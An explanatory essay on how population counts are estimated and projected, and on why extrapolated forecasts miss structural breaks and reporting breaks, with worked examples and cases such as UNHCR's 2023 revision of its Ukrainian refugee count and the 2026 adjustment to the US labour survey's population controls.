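# Structural breaks in population counts and why extrapolating forecasts miss them

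## How population counts are produced and projected

A population count is the number of people living in a country, region or town on a stated date. Governments use these counts to plan schools, housing and pensions, so they also need figures for future years. Statistical agencies produce most of those figures by extending past patterns, which works because populations usually change slowly. It works badly after a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the counts, such as a new border policy that sharply cuts the number of migrants arriving each year. A break can come from a change in people's movements or in how an agency measures them.

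### The accounting identity

Only births, deaths and moves change the number of people in a place. Write P(t) for the population at the start of year t, B(t) and D(t) for the births and deaths during that year, and M(t) for net migration, which is arrivals minus departures. Then

P(t+1) = P(t) + B(t) − D(t) + M(t)

A population's growth equals natural increase (births minus deaths) plus net migration. Demographers call this the balancing equation. It is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever causes the births, deaths and moves.

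The United States added 3.2 million people in the year to July 2024 and 1.8 million in the year to July 2025, according to the Iowa Data Center's *2025 Population estimates for the U.S. and States* (2026), which reprints the official release. Net international migration accounted for 2.7 million of the first year's growth, which leaves about half a million for natural increase. If natural increase stayed roughly the same the next year, net migration must have fallen to about 1.3 million.

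A population is a stock, the number of people at a given date. Births, deaths and moves are flows, the numbers of events over a period. A flow can halve within a year while the stock keeps rising, as the US population did in 2025, when annual growth slowed from 1.0% to 0.5%. On a graph of the stock alone, a large change in migration appears as a slight bend in a rising line. Net migration also leaves out how many people move in each direction. It is zero both for a country that 300,000 people enter and 300,000 leave and for a country that nobody enters or leaves.

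### Where the numbers come from

A census is an attempt to count every person in a territory individually, as of a single date, and is meant to be repeated at regular intervals. It measures population size directly, though enumerators miss some people and count others twice. Some countries then survey a sample of households again to estimate the error.

A population register is a continuously updated list of residents. Officials add births and arrivals and remove deaths and departures, so a register yields both stocks and flows if people report their moves, but many do not. De Beer (2000), in *Dealing with uncertainty in population forecasting*, reports that a considerable part of emigration from the Netherlands went unreported, so officials removed these people from the register only after discovering that they no longer lived at their registered address. Dutch forecasters added these administrative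 corrections to net migration.

An agency calculates an annual population estimate by taking a base population, usually from the last census, and updating it with the balancing equation, using whatever records of births, deaths and moves it can get. A survey, by contrast, questions a sample and scales up the answers.

Migration is often not measured directly. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which covers 237 countries and areas, in many cases derives net migration as a residual. Analysts correct two censuses for known errors, calculate the growth between them, and subtract natural increase (births minus deaths) over the same years. They attribute the remainder to migration, so the migration figure also includes any uncorrected error in the censuses, the births or the deaths.

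### Vintages, and why the latest figure is partly a projection

Agencies revise their population estimates, often for years that seemed settled. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Updates to the Data and Methodology Used to Produce Population Estimates* (2026) describes the U.S. procedure. Each year the Bureau's staff calculate a complete series of estimates, called a vintage, from the most recent census date to 1 July of the current year. Each new vintage replaces every figure in the previous one. The estimate of the U.S. population in July 2023 may therefore differ between Vintages 2023, 2024 and 2025, so to test an old forecast fairly, researchers have to state which vintage they compare it with.

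The newest estimate in a vintage rests on the least complete data. Vintage 2025 ends on 1 July 2025, but complete birth and death records were available only through 2023, and provisional national totals through June 2025. The Bureau estimates international migration using the American Community Survey, a large household survey whose latest results were for 2024. Tax records, which show moves within the country, were nearly current. Staff fill the gaps by projecting the older data forward under assumptions about recent trends. A forecaster who uses the newest estimate as the forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecast uses, may therefore start from a number that is already partly extrapolated.

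The time lag between data and estimates has caused problems when the population was changing fast. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the available death records did not yet include the rise in deaths, and the survey-based migration figures did not yet reflect a large change in international flows. The U.S. Census Bureau corrected both with newer files and data from other agencies. In Vintage 2024, it made a similar adjustment for the refugees, asylum seekers and other humanitarian migrants who had entered since 2022.

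Revisions also shift estimated population between places. The economist Kolko describes in *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates* how the Bureau first distributed the humanitarian migrants across states in the same proportions as immigrants in the household survey, then redistributed them in Vintage 2025 to match filings in immigration courts. This raised the estimated 2024 populations of New York, Colorado and Louisiana and lowered those of Florida, Hawaii, Alaska and Washington DC.

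Statisticians sometimes revise population estimates decades later. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a National Research Council review of past world population projections, counted 17 changes to the UN's estimate of the 1950 world population in yearbooks published from 1951 to 1996. Nigeria's 1991 census led to a cut of almost 30% in estimates of that country's population. Later data showed that the starting populations in past country projections were wrong by about 3% on average. This initial error explained at least 60% of the bias in projected population after five years but only about 10% after thirty, because errors in projected births, deaths and migration had by then become larger.

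### Extrapolating a single series

The simplest way to project a population is to extend the series of past counts. For example, a town's last five annual counts might be 100,000, 102,000, 104,000, 106,000 and 107,000.

With a fitted straight line, the forecaster chooses the intercept a and slope b in

y(t) = a + b·t

so that the squared gaps between the line and the counts add up to as little as possible, and then reads the line off at future dates. For the town the slope is 1,800 people a year and the forecast for next year is 109,200. The line stands at 107,400 in the fifth year, above the actual count of 107,000, and the forecast continues from the line.

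A random walk with drift starts from the latest count instead:

y(t) = y(t−1) + c + e(t)

Here e(t) is a random error and c is the drift, the average change per period. The forecast h years ahead is the last count plus h times c. The town grew by 7,000 over four intervals, so the drift is 1,750 and next year's forecast is 108,750.

An autoregression relates each value to earlier values of the same series. The first-order version, AR(1), is

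y(t) = μ + φ·(y(t−1) − μ) + e(t)

where μ is a long-run mean and φ, in most demographic uses a number between 0 and 1, is the share of any departure from the mean that survives into the next period. After h periods the expected departure is φ to the power h times the present one, so the forecast slides back towards μ. This suits a rate or a growth figure better than a population that keeps rising. Applied to the town's yearly growth, with a mean of 1,750 and an assumed φ of 0.5, it works as follows. Growth last year was 1,000, which is 750 below the mean; the forecast for next year is half as far below, at 1,375, giving a population of 108,375. The year after that, expected growth climbs to about 1,560.

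Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models include the random walk with drift, the AR(1) and the autoregression on the town's growth as special cases. The forecaster replaces the series with its period-to-period changes as many times as needed to remove the trend, then relates each change to past changes and past forecast errors.

In each method, the forecaster estimates a few quantities from past data, such as a slope, a drift or a mean, and assumes they will stay the same. A break that changes those quantities therefore causes forecast errors.

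### The cohort-component method

Most national agencies project population with the cohort-component method, which applies the balancing equation separately to each age and sex. A cohort is a group of people born in the same year, and the components are births, deaths and migration. Agencies rarely extend the total directly.

If a population has 10,000 women aged 30 at the start of a year and one in a thousand dies during the year, 9,990 reach the age of 31. If net migration at that age is 60, the projected number of women aged 31 is 10,050. At a fertility rate of 100 births per 1,000 women, the same group has about 1,000 babies, roughly 512 boys and 488 girls if 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. The forecaster adjusts these numbers for infant deaths and migration, then enters them in the next year's population at age 0. Repeating the calculation for every age and both sexes gives the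 next year's population, which becomes the base for the year after. In matrix form, the whole step is **P**(t+1) = **G** **P**(t), where **P** is the list of numbers by age and **G** is a table of the rates, known as a Leslie matrix.

The method's main strength is that it uses the age structure. People who will be 50 in twenty years are already 30, so a forecaster can foresee a wave of retirements, or a shrinking number of potential mothers, that extrapolating the total population would miss. The National Research Council found that past projections for major world regions were within about 2% for people aged roughly 15 to 64. The large errors were among young children and the very old.

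The survival, fertility and migration rates must be projected first, which is why the UN Population Division calls the procedure "not a complete projection method on its own". De Beer distinguishes three ways to project them. A forecaster can extrapolate a component's own past, explain it with other variables such as education or income, or rely on expectations about what will change. The second approach still requires forecasts of the explanatory variables, and their effect on births or migration may change.

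In practice much of the work falls to the extrapolation methods described above. The UN's 2024 projections use these:

| Component | How the UN projects it |
|---|---|
| Mortality | Life expectancy follows a random walk with drift. The drift comes from a curve fitted to past gains at each level of life expectancy, leaving out 2020 and 2021. |
| Fertility, where the long historical decline is still under way | The rate falls along a curve estimated from the country's own past and from other countries' declines. |
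| Fertility, where the decline has ended and a recovery has begun | An AR(1) fluctuates around a long-run level for each country, averaging 1.62 children per woman in 2100. |
| Net migration | An AR(1) applies to the net number of migrants per 1,000 people, fitted by default to 1950–2023. |

Other methods, including versions of the Lee-Carter model for death rates, provide the detail by age. Analysts also use judgement, most heavily for migration. UN analysts chose a different fitting period for 42 countries, set the year when migration would return to a baseline level for 28, and imposed a long-run rate for 32. For Germany, they fitted the model to 1950–2021 and assumed that migration would return to its baseline by 2026, with two thirds of recent refugees going home.

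So a projection can follow every cohort in detail and still be an extrapolation. Consistent with this, De Beer reviews several comparisons in which direct extrapolations of total population did as well as official cohort-component forecasts, or better. In one, a logistic growth curve with a changing coefficient, which levels off as the population nears a ceiling, would have predicted the total Dutch population more accurately than the official forecasts did. De Beer would still keep such curves only as benchmarks, because they ignore age structure and users need to know how many children and pensioners to expect. This is a good reason to prefer the cohort-component method, but it doesn't show that the method can predict a turn in fertility or migration.

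### Forecasts and projections

A projection gives the population that would follow if certain assumptions held, whereas a forecast gives the forecaster's best judgement of what will happen. For example, the UN publishes a scenario with zero migration from 2024 onwards. It is meant to be compared with the main scenario to isolate the effect of migration, so the fact that people do migrate doesn't make it wrong.

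Agencies tend to label everything a projection, which de Beer attributes mainly to uncertainty. He reports the demographer Nico Keilman's objection that users must then judge whether the assumptions are plausible, which the agency's own staff are better equipped to do. Users treat the main series as a forecast anyway. When an agency presents one path as the most likely, it is reasonable to judge that path as a forecast. The UN in effect presents its medium scenario this way, building it from the centre of thousands of simulated paths.

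### Which component is hardest to predict

Demographers usually rank mortality as the most predictable of the three components, followed by fertility and then migration. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) give the standard reasons in *Forecasting*. Mortality is mainly a biological process that medical technology moderates, fertility is partly biological and partly behavioural, and migration is wholly social and behavioural.

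Forecasters can project births and deaths by multiplying a rate by the known number of people at risk. But future immigrants live elsewhere, and for most kinds of immigration there is no sensible group to which a rate could apply. De Beer notes that forecasters therefore usually project immigration as an absolute number. The U.S. Census Bureau adds that migration can change dramatically in a short time and that data on it are limited, whereas records of births and deaths are nearly complete.

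Past errors support placing migration last. In the UN and World Bank projections that the National Research Council examined, forecasters got the direction of net migration right in only 60% of cases. Many of these mistakes barely affected the projected total, because net migration was small relative to the population in most countries and periods. The serious errors came from sudden movements, such as labour migration to the oil-rich states or flight from war, which pushed net migration above 5% of the population a year in a few mostly small countries.

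Errors in fertility accounted for three to four times as much of the error in projected population as errors in mortality did. Their effect grew with the length of the projection, because an error in the number of births later becomes an error in the number of parents. Migration errors mattered at least as much as fertility errors, but their contribution was about the same at every horizon. Migration errors cancel out in the world total, since every emigrant from one country is an immigrant to another. This helps explain why the UN's 1958 projection of world population in 2000 was off by only 3.6%, while thirty-year projections for single countries were off by 17% on average.

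## What a structural break is and how it differs from a reversal

In a statistical model, a structural break appears as a lasting change in the parameters, such as the drift or the mean around which net migration fluctuates. A reversal is a change in the sign of growth, from rising to falling or the other way. Anyone can see a reversal in the final counts, but a break lies in the process behind them, so finding one takes a model of that process. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write the general case as a regression whose coefficients change at m dates, which divide the series into m + 1 periods called regimes:

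y(t) = β·x(t) + δⱼ·z(t) + u(t), for every year t in regime j

Here y is the series, x and z are explanatory variables and u is a random error. The coefficients β are the same in every regime, while δ takes a new value in each. The structural change is partial if some coefficients stay fixed and pure if all of them can change. A border policy that lowers net migration but doesn't affect death rates causes a partial change. An analyst who treats it as partial can use the whole series to estimate the unchanged coefficients, which makes those estimates more precise.

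### Five kinds of change

Suppose a town's first three annual counts are 50,000, 51,000 and 52,000. If that trend continued, the next three would be 53,000, 54,000 and 55,000, but something disrupts it after the third count. The step S(t) is 0 up to year 3 and 1 from year 4 onwards, and the impulse I(t) is 1 in year 4 only. The table shows three kinds of change to the town's population and two to a country's net migration. The random error e(t) is zero in the population examples.

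| Change | Formula | Example, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | y(t) = a + b·t + d·I(t) + e(t) | Population: 50, 51, 52, 48, 54, 55 |
| Level shift | y(t) = a + b·t + d·S(t) + e(t) | Population: 50, 51, 52, 48, 49, 50 |
| Slope change | y(t) = a + b·t + g·(t − 3)·S(t) + e(t) | Population: 50, 51, 52, 52.4, 52.8, 53.2 |
| Location shift | x(t) = μ + k·S(t) + e(t) | Net migration: 21, 19, 20, 12, 11, 13 |
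| Change in variance | x(t) = μ + e(t), where e(t) has variance σ₁² up to year 3 and σ₂² afterwards | Net migration: 21, 19, 20, 12, 29, 19 |

A pulse disappears, so it is not a structural break. A disturbance may also fade over several years. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, call this a temporary change, in which a fraction δ of the effect remains from each period to the next. δ is 0 for a pulse and 1 for a level shift. With δ = 0.7, the value they recommend for identifying temporary changes, a loss of 5,000 people shrinks to 3,500 after one year and to about 840 after five.

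Economists also distinguish a change of level from a change of slope. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) modelled the 1929 crash as a sudden drop in the level of long-run economic series, and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock as a change in the slope of US output.

A location shift has the same formula as a level shift, but without the trend. It occurs in a variable that fluctuates around a mean, such as a migration rate or yearly growth. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (2010), Clements and Hendry identify such shifts as the main cause of systematic forecast failure. In the table, the mean of net migration falls from 20,000 to 12,000. A forecaster who keeps predicting 20,000 will overestimate net migration by about 8,000 every year.

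Other parameter changes may harm forecasts less. Suppose net migration follows an AR(1) with an unchanged mean, and φ, the share of a departure from the mean that remains after each year, falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Net migration then returns to its mean faster after a surge. Forecasts that still use 0.8 will be less accurate, but their overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel. Clements and Hendry call this a stochastic break and note that it can be hard to detect. A rise in variance also leaves the central forecast right on average, though any range the forecaster publishes around it will be too narrow.

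### From flows to stocks

The same event looks different in a population count (a stock) and in yearly growth (a flow), which is the difference between successive counts. *Unit roots, nonlinearities and structural breaks* (Haldrup, Kruse and colleagues, 2012) describes how differencing changes each kind of break. A level shift in the original series becomes an impulse in the differenced one, and a slope change becomes a level shift. A demographer converting flows to stocks applies the same rules in reverse.

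A hypothetical country of 10 million people grows by 400,000 a year, 300,000 from net migration and 100,000 from natural increase. The table shows how three different events in year 3 would affect it.

| Event in year 3 | Published growth in years 1 to 5, in thousands | Published population, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400, 400, 400, 400, 400 | 10.0, 10.4, 10.8, 11.2, 11.6, 12.0 |
| Net migration falls by 200,000 a year for good | 400, 400, 200, 200, 200 | 10.0, 10.4, 10.8, 11.0, 11.2, 11.4 |
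| An extra 500,000 people leave, once | 400, 400, −100, 400, 400 | 10.0, 10.4, 10.8, 10.7, 11.1, 11.5 |
| A new census shows that the old count was 500,000 too high | 400, 400, −100, 400, 400 | 10.0, 10.4, 10.8, 10.7, 11.1, 11.5 |

The lasting fall in net migration is a location shift in the migration flow and a slope change in the population stock. The population falls another 200,000 behind its old path every year.

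The mass departure is a pulse in the flow but a level shift in the stock, because the people who left stay away. Growth is back to normal a year later, but the population remains 500,000 below its old path. That figure is approximate because the emigrants will also have their future children elsewhere. If most of the emigrants are young adults, births will be lower for decades and the gap will widen.

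The corrected count produces the same published figures as the mass departure, although no additional people left. The growth of −100,000 in year 3 is a false spike, created by subtracting an old, inflated count from a new, accurate one. It disappears if the agency also revises the earlier counts. A forecaster can't tell a correction from a mass departure from the totals alone, and needs records of departures or the agency's notes on its methods.

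### A reversal without a break

A population can turn from growth to decline while every parameter stays the same. Suppose growth in year t is

250,000 − 50,000·t

so that it shrinks by 50,000 every year. Starting from 10 million, the counts are 10.00, 10.20, 10.35, 10.45 and 10.50 million, followed by 10.50, 10.45 and 10.35 million. The population peaks and then declines, but the numbers 250,000 and 50,000 never change. Something like this can happen in an ageing country, as births slowly fall and deaths slowly rise.

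A forecaster who fits a straight line to the first five counts gets a slope of 125,000 a year. The line reaches 10.925 million at the eighth count, 575,000 above the actual population. The error comes from fitting a constant-growth model to a population whose growth was always shrinking. Clements and Hendry list such mis-specification as a source of forecast error separate from breaks, and they argue that rigorous testing ought to reveal it.

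Here the warning is visible before the peak. The first five counts differ from the fitted line by −50,000, +25,000, +50,000, +25,000 and −50,000, an arch that random errors would seldom produce. A forecaster who noticed it could model the change in growth instead. Growth falls by 50,000 every year, and extending that pattern gives the peak and the decline exactly. Real data would be noisier but would still contain a pattern to find, whereas a future change of border policy leaves no trace in past counts.

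### A break without a reversal

Suppose net migration falls from 800,000 a year to 300,000 and stays there, while natural increase remains at 200,000. Annual population growth halves from 1,000,000 to 500,000. The mean of net migration has changed permanently, so this is a structural break, but the population is still rising. Forecasts that assume the old growth continues are 500,000 too high after one year and 2.5 million too high after five.

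A fall in net migration reverses population growth only if the fall is larger than the previous growth. In this example, net migration would have to drop by more than a million, to below −200,000. In a country where deaths exceed births by 400,000, the same fall from 800,000 to 300,000 would turn growth of 400,000 into a loss of 100,000. Two countries can therefore have the same break in migration, but only one starts to shrink.

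The break and the reversal can also be years apart. Suppose that after the fall in net migration, natural increase declines by 50,000 a year. Growth then takes ten years to go from 500,000 to zero, instead of the twenty it would have taken without the break. An analyst who looks for a cause around the date of the peak would find nothing unusual, because the break that brought the peak forward happened a decade earlier.

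### Why a break looks like a random fluctuation at first

In the town's series, the fourth count is 5,000 below the trend, at 48,000, under both the pulse and the level shift. The fifth count is 54,000 after a pulse and 49,000 after a level shift, so a forecaster has to wait a year to find out which it was.

Chen and Liu show that this holds generally. They consider four types of disturbance: a pulse, a temporary change, a level shift and an "innovational outlier", which is a shock that affects the series in the same way as an ordinary error. For each type, they estimate the size of the disturbance by comparing the model's errors from its date onwards with the pattern that type would produce. When the disturbance occurs at the last observation, there is only one error to compare, and all four estimates equal it. A forecaster starting from that observation therefore cannot tell from the data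 which type of disturbance has occurred.

Random variation makes the wait longer. Suppose net migration has averaged 20,000 with a standard deviation of 5,000, and this year it is 12,000. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, a figure this low or lower occurs by chance about once in 18 years. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance of a lasting shift to a mean of 12,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shift has happened is then only 16%. If the next two years also come in at 12,000, the probability rises to 48% and then 78%. The evidence builds even more slowly where low years tend to follow one another without a break, as they do in an AR(1) with a high φ.

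Knowledge from outside the series can help. A forecaster who knows that a government has just closed a border has reason to expect lower migration, but still doesn't know how far it will fall or for how long. Clements and Hendry trace breaks to political, legal, social and technological changes, among others, and observe that breaks are generally easier to understand afterwards than when they occur.

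### The objection that a break depends on the model

Clements and Hendry write that a structural break is "as much a feature of the model" as of the process that generates the data. They illustrate this with an autoregression whose coefficients change at a certain date. An analyst who fits constant coefficients finds a break. If the analyst adds a step variable, and lets it interact with every term, the coefficients of the enlarged model are constant and the break is gone. For the fall in net migration from 800,000 to 300,000, the enlarged model is

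M(t) = 800,000 − 500,000·S(t) + e(t)

where S(t) is now 0 before the fall and 1 after it. The numbers 800,000 and 500,000 hold for the whole period.

The objection is correct as far as it goes, so a claim about a break is incomplete until it names a model and a parameter. But the enlarged model would not have helped anyone forecasting before the fall, because it required knowing when S(t) would change from 0 to 1. Clements and Hendry assume that forecasters usually don't know this.

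A richer model can sometimes usefully remove a break. Suppose births drop from 100,000 to 80,000 over a few years because a small generation has reached childbearing age. A forecaster who extrapolates the number of births would face a location shift. In a cohort-component projection, fertility rates stay constant and only the number of potential mothers falls, by a fifth. Unlike the date of a step, that fall is already visible in the age structure.

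Another version of the objection treats large shocks as ordinary ones. Haldrup and colleagues point out that a random walk can be regarded as having a level shift at every date, because every error permanently changes the level of the series. On this view, a mass departure is an unusually large error. Perron instead assumed that two events, the 1929 crash and the slowdown after 1973, came from outside the process that generated the other fluctuations. Allowing for one break per series, Perron concluded that 11 of 14 long-run economic series fluctuated around a stable trend and were not random walks. That conclusion depends on the assumption, which readers may or may not accept.

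The choice gets harder with several breaks. In *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* (1994), Stock notes that an analyst who posits many breaks has to ask whether they are better treated as random. Haldrup and colleagues describe a model of this kind. Its mean stays the same in most years but has a small probability of moving by a random amount. That probability and the typical size of a move are constant, so the model itself has no structural break even though its mean shifts.

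Such a model mainly changes the forecast's stated uncertainty. The random moves average zero, so the central forecast of the mean is still its latest estimate, as it would be if no shift were possible. But if p is 5% a year and the moves have a standard deviation of 400,000, the uncertainty about the mean of net migration ten years ahead has a standard deviation of about 280,000. A constant-mean model leaves out this uncertainty. The weakness of allowing for shifts is that p is hard to estimate. Seventy years of records with one large shift provide very little evidence of how often such shifts happen or which way the next one will go.

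## When the count changes but the population does not

A reporting break is a change in a published count that comes from new definitions, sources or methods, with no matching change in the population. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, produced a large one in 2023, when its count of refugees from Ukraine recorded across Europe fell 28% in eight weeks, from 8,255,288 on 16 May to 5,976,100 on 11 July. The war was still going on, and far fewer than 2.3 million refugees went home in that time.

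### How UNHCR's count fell by 2.3 million

The count had been rising slowly, from 8,054,405 on 9 February (UNHCR, *Ukraine Situation Flash Update #40*, 2023) to 8,172,189 on 18 April (UNHCR, *Ukraine Situation Flash Update #45*, 2023). A forecaster who extended the average rise from 9 February to 16 May, about 2,100 people a day, would have expected 8.37 million on 11 July. UNHCR's (2023) figure for that day was 2.4 million lower.

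Refugees from Ukraine in Poland apply for a PESEL, the national identification number. UNHCR's *Ukraine Emergency* (2023), a factsheet on Poland, gives totals of 1.6 million applications since March 2022 and 997,932 people with an active registration on 25 June 2023. The application total never falls, because it still includes applicants who have left. The active total excludes anyone who has been abroad for more than 30 days, according to *Integrative attitudes of Ukrainian war refugees in two neighboring European countries*, a survey whose sample design relied on the Polish figures.

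Before the break, UNHCR used the cumulative total for Poland. *High self-selection of Ukrainian refugees into Europe*, a study of refugees in Kraków and Vienna, cites the agency's figure of over 1.6 million people hosted in Poland in May 2023. By 1 August the agency listed 968,390, according to its *Ukraine Situation Flash Update #52* (2023). The switch removed about 600,000 people from the count, roughly a quarter of the overall fall.

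A change in the Russian figure removed far more. UNHCR's *Monthly Digest Russia April 2023* (2023) reported that 2,852,395 refugees had arrived in Russia between 24 February and 4 October 2022, and marked the number as awaiting an update from Russia's emergencies ministry. UNHCR's *Monthly Digest Russia May 2023* (2023) added a second figure of 1,275,315 refugees recorded in Russia as of 31 December 2022. UNHCR's *Monthly Digest Russia June 2023* (2023) kept both numbers but relabelled the 2,852,395 as border crossings. A count of crossings includes someone who crosses three times as three, and it does not subtract people who pass through Russia to another country.

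The European total had included the larger number. Modern Globe's *Mapped Ukrainian refugee destinations by the numbers*, which uses UNHCR data from 11 March 2023, gives Russia 35% of the refugees, and 2.85 million is 35% of the total at that time. After the revision, Ruban's *Nearly 5 million refugees from Ukraine are abroad* cited a figure of 1.303 million for Russia at the start of June. Both numbers in the Russian digests describe 2022, so people moving between May and July 2023 cannot explain the gap between them.

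Ruban's figures also show 520,700 registrations in Czechia but only 341,700 refugees present. With that country added, the pieces cover the whole fall:

| Country | Old figure | New figure | Difference | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,852,395 | 1,275,315 | −1,577,080 | 69% |
| Poland | about 1,600,000 | 997,932 | about −600,000 | 26% |
| Czechia | 520,700 | 341,700 | −179,000 | 8% |
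| All others (remainder) | | | about +80,000 | −3% |
| Europe | 8,255,288 | 5,976,100 | −2,279,188 | 100% |

The Czech row is based on the assumption that UNHCR had been counting registrations there, as its rules allowed. UNHCR's *Ukraine Refugee Situation* (2022), an explanatory note from June 2022, defines the count as the estimated number of refugees currently present in European countries. Where a country had no official estimate, staff added together its registrations and asylum applications. The agency called the result conservative, which was reasonable in the first months, when many refugees had yet to register. Later, as people moved on and their registrations remained in the records, the same rule led to overcounting.

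UNHCR issued a new explanatory note with the 2023 revision. The note is dated 1 June in its catalogue entry, *Ukraine Refugee Situation* (UNHCR, 2023), and was uploaded on 14 June. The file under that entry is now a November 2025 revision, which bases its figures for most of the EU on counts of active beneficiaries of temporary protection (UNHCR, 2025). The table's breakdown of the fall is therefore based on country figures from before and after the break. The dates of those figures do not match exactly, and some real movement may be mixed in.

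A reporting break can bring a count closer to the truth, but the corrected total may still be wrong. Russian authorities supplied both Russian numbers, and Russian officials have also claimed between 4.8 and 5.3 million refugees from Ukraine. In a report cited by Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's fake refugee haven* (2023), the Civic Assistance Committee, a Russian organisation that helps refugees, said such claims could be greatly exaggerated.

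### Italy's unrenewed permits

Two agencies may also handle the same change differently. In June 2025 Italy changed how it reports beneficiaries of temporary protection to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It began to include only people who had applied to renew their residence permits, adding each person in the month of renewal. An Italian decree had already extended protection for a year and given beneficiaries until 4 March 2026 to apply, so people who hadn't yet applied were still legally protected but no longer counted in the statistics.

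A series built this way drops sharply when the rule changes, then climbs as people renew. A forecaster could mistake the drop and climb for a mass departure from Italy followed by a wave of arrivals. To avoid that mistake, UNHCR (2025) kept using the Italian figure for May 2025. But as long as it does so, the Italian part of the European total will stay the same even when people really arrive or leave.

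### When the base is wrong

National population counts also have reporting breaks, most visibly after a census, because errors in recorded births, deaths and migration accumulate between censuses. Germany's Federal Statistical Office counted about 82.7 million residents in its May 2022 census, roughly 1.4 million fewer than the official figure carried forward from the 2011 census. Unreported emigration, as in the Dutch register, can cause such an overcount.

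If the German error built up evenly over those eleven years, the old series overstated growth by about 127,000 people a year. A forecaster who corrects only the false one-year loss of 1.4 million would still overestimate future growth, because a drift estimated from the old counts is also too high.

An error in a population base can carry over into other statistics calculated from it. The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN agency, estimates how many people the war has displaced within Ukraine by scaling up survey results to a population base. Its estimate fell from 5.1 million to 3.7 million. According to UNHCR's *Ukraine Situation Flash Update #63* (2024), this was mainly because IOM switched to a base that accounted for some 6.2 million refugees who had left the country, not because people had returned home.

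The smaller base probably explains only part of the fall. If the old base was Ukraine's pre-war population of about 41 million, removing 6.2 million people from it lowers every scaled-up figure by 15%, which would bring 5.1 million down to 4.3 million. The other 600,000 would have to come from further changes in the method or from a real fall in the share of people displaced. Even when an agency says a change is mainly methodological, part of it may be real.

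### Population controls in the US labour force survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. The U.S. Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each person in the sample represents thousands of residents, and that number is the person's weight. Statisticians adjust the weights until the weighted totals match population totals from outside the survey, called population controls. The survey can show what share of adults have jobs, but its count of adults comes from the controls.

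The controls are projections. *Measuring the 2020s Immigration Surge and Decline* (Edelberg, Foote and colleagues, 2026) explains that at the end of 2024 the Census Bureau published monthly projections through December 2025, using household survey answers collected during 2023. When the Bureau produces new projections a year later, the CPS switches to them without revising the months already published, so any error in the old projections appears as a jump between two months.

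In early 2026 that jump was downwards. The Bureau had overestimated immigration in 2025, and its new figure for the population in December 2025 was 724,000 lower than the old one. Kolko estimated what this would do to the survey's totals:

| Total | Estimated adjustment |
|---|---|
| Population | −724,000 |
| Adult population | −580,000 to −590,000 |
| Labour force | −370,000 to −410,000 |
| Employment | −350,000 to −380,000 |

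Kolko obtained the ranges by applying two sets of ratios to the 724,000, one for the whole population and one for immigrants who had arrived since 2020. The ratios include the share who are adults, the share of adults in the labour force and the share with jobs. An analyst who subtracts the last employment figure on the old controls from the first on the new ones will find a loss of about 350,000 jobs that comes only from the adjustment, on top of any real change that month.

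Population revisions affect ratios much less than levels. On Kolko's figures, the number of unemployed people falls by only 20,000 to 30,000, and the labour force falls too. Edelberg and colleagues find that such revisions hardly affect the unemployment rate, though a change in the population's age mix can change the share of adults in the labour force. A forecaster who has a choice can therefore avoid most of this kind of break by forecasting the rate.

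### A fall in foreign-born residents that need not be emigration

The same survey showed the foreign-born population falling by 1.4 million in five months, from 53.3 million in January 2025 to 51.9 million in June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* warns that such a fall can come from non-response, coverage error (when the sample misses some kinds of household) or the population controls, as well as from people leaving.

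Non-response and the controls can together distort the estimates. Suppose a sample of 100 people represents 1 million people of the same age and sex, so each stands for 10,000. Sixty of the sample were born in the country and 40 abroad. If ten of the foreign-born stop answering, the control for the group is still 1 million, so each of the remaining 90 stands for about 11,100. The estimated number of foreign-born falls from 400,000 to 333,000, and the number of native-born rises from 600,000 to 667,000, although nobody has moved. Immigrants who fear deportation might well avoid a government interviewer, so a crackdown could lower the estimated number of immigrants through non-response as well as through departures.

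Emigration is also unlikely to explain the whole fall. Edelberg and colleagues put net immigration for all of 2025 between −525,000 and +115,000. Even a net loss of 525,000 over the year is much smaller than a fall of 1.4 million in five months. Deaths explain a little of the difference, because they reduce the foreign-born population and births in the country don't add to it.

Part of the fall was probably real. Census staff found that a Mexican household survey recorded more people who had been living in the United States a year earlier, so they raised their estimates of emigration. They also used the trend in the CPS as one guide to emigration, though its sample is small. Edelberg and colleagues, however, say the CPS is not a source of immigration estimates. Their caution seems right for the number of people who left, because the survey can't distinguish emigrants from people who have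 stopped answering.

### Separating a reporting break from a real change

After a sudden jump in a count, a forecaster should begin with the method notes from before and after it, because the definition may have changed even if the title has not. In 2022, UNHCR's total for border crossings from Ukraine covered Ukrainians and other nationals entering seven neighbouring countries, including Russia and Belarus. Since May 2025, it has covered only Ukrainians crossing into five countries to the west and south-west. Anyone comparing totals from before and after that date would find a drop caused by the new definition rather than by fewer people crossing. Agencies sometimes overwrite their notes, as UNHCR did with the one from June 2023, so it helps to save copies.

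Comparing vintages gives a direct measure of the artefact. The population on a past date can't change, so if two vintages give different figures for that date, the whole difference is revision. Let O(t) be the figure for date t in the old vintage and N(t) the figure in the new one. The apparent change from date 0 to date 1 then splits in two:

N(1) − O(0) = [N(0) − O(0)] + [N(1) − N(0)]

The first bracket is the reporting break. The second is the change in the new vintage, measured the same way at both dates. For the CPS population, the first bracket is −724,000 for December 2025. In the new projections, the population grows by 819,000 over the following year. An analyst who mixed the vintages would find growth of only 95,000 and might conclude that the US population had almost stopped growing.

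Some agencies do not publish full vintages, and then the best substitute is an overlap, a period for which both the old and the new measure exist. Poland has several:

| Date | Cumulative applications | Active registrations | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | about 1.5 million | 1,017,655 | 68% |
| June 2023 | 1.6 million | 997,932 | 62% |
| August 2023 | almost 1.7 million | 970,959 | about 57% |

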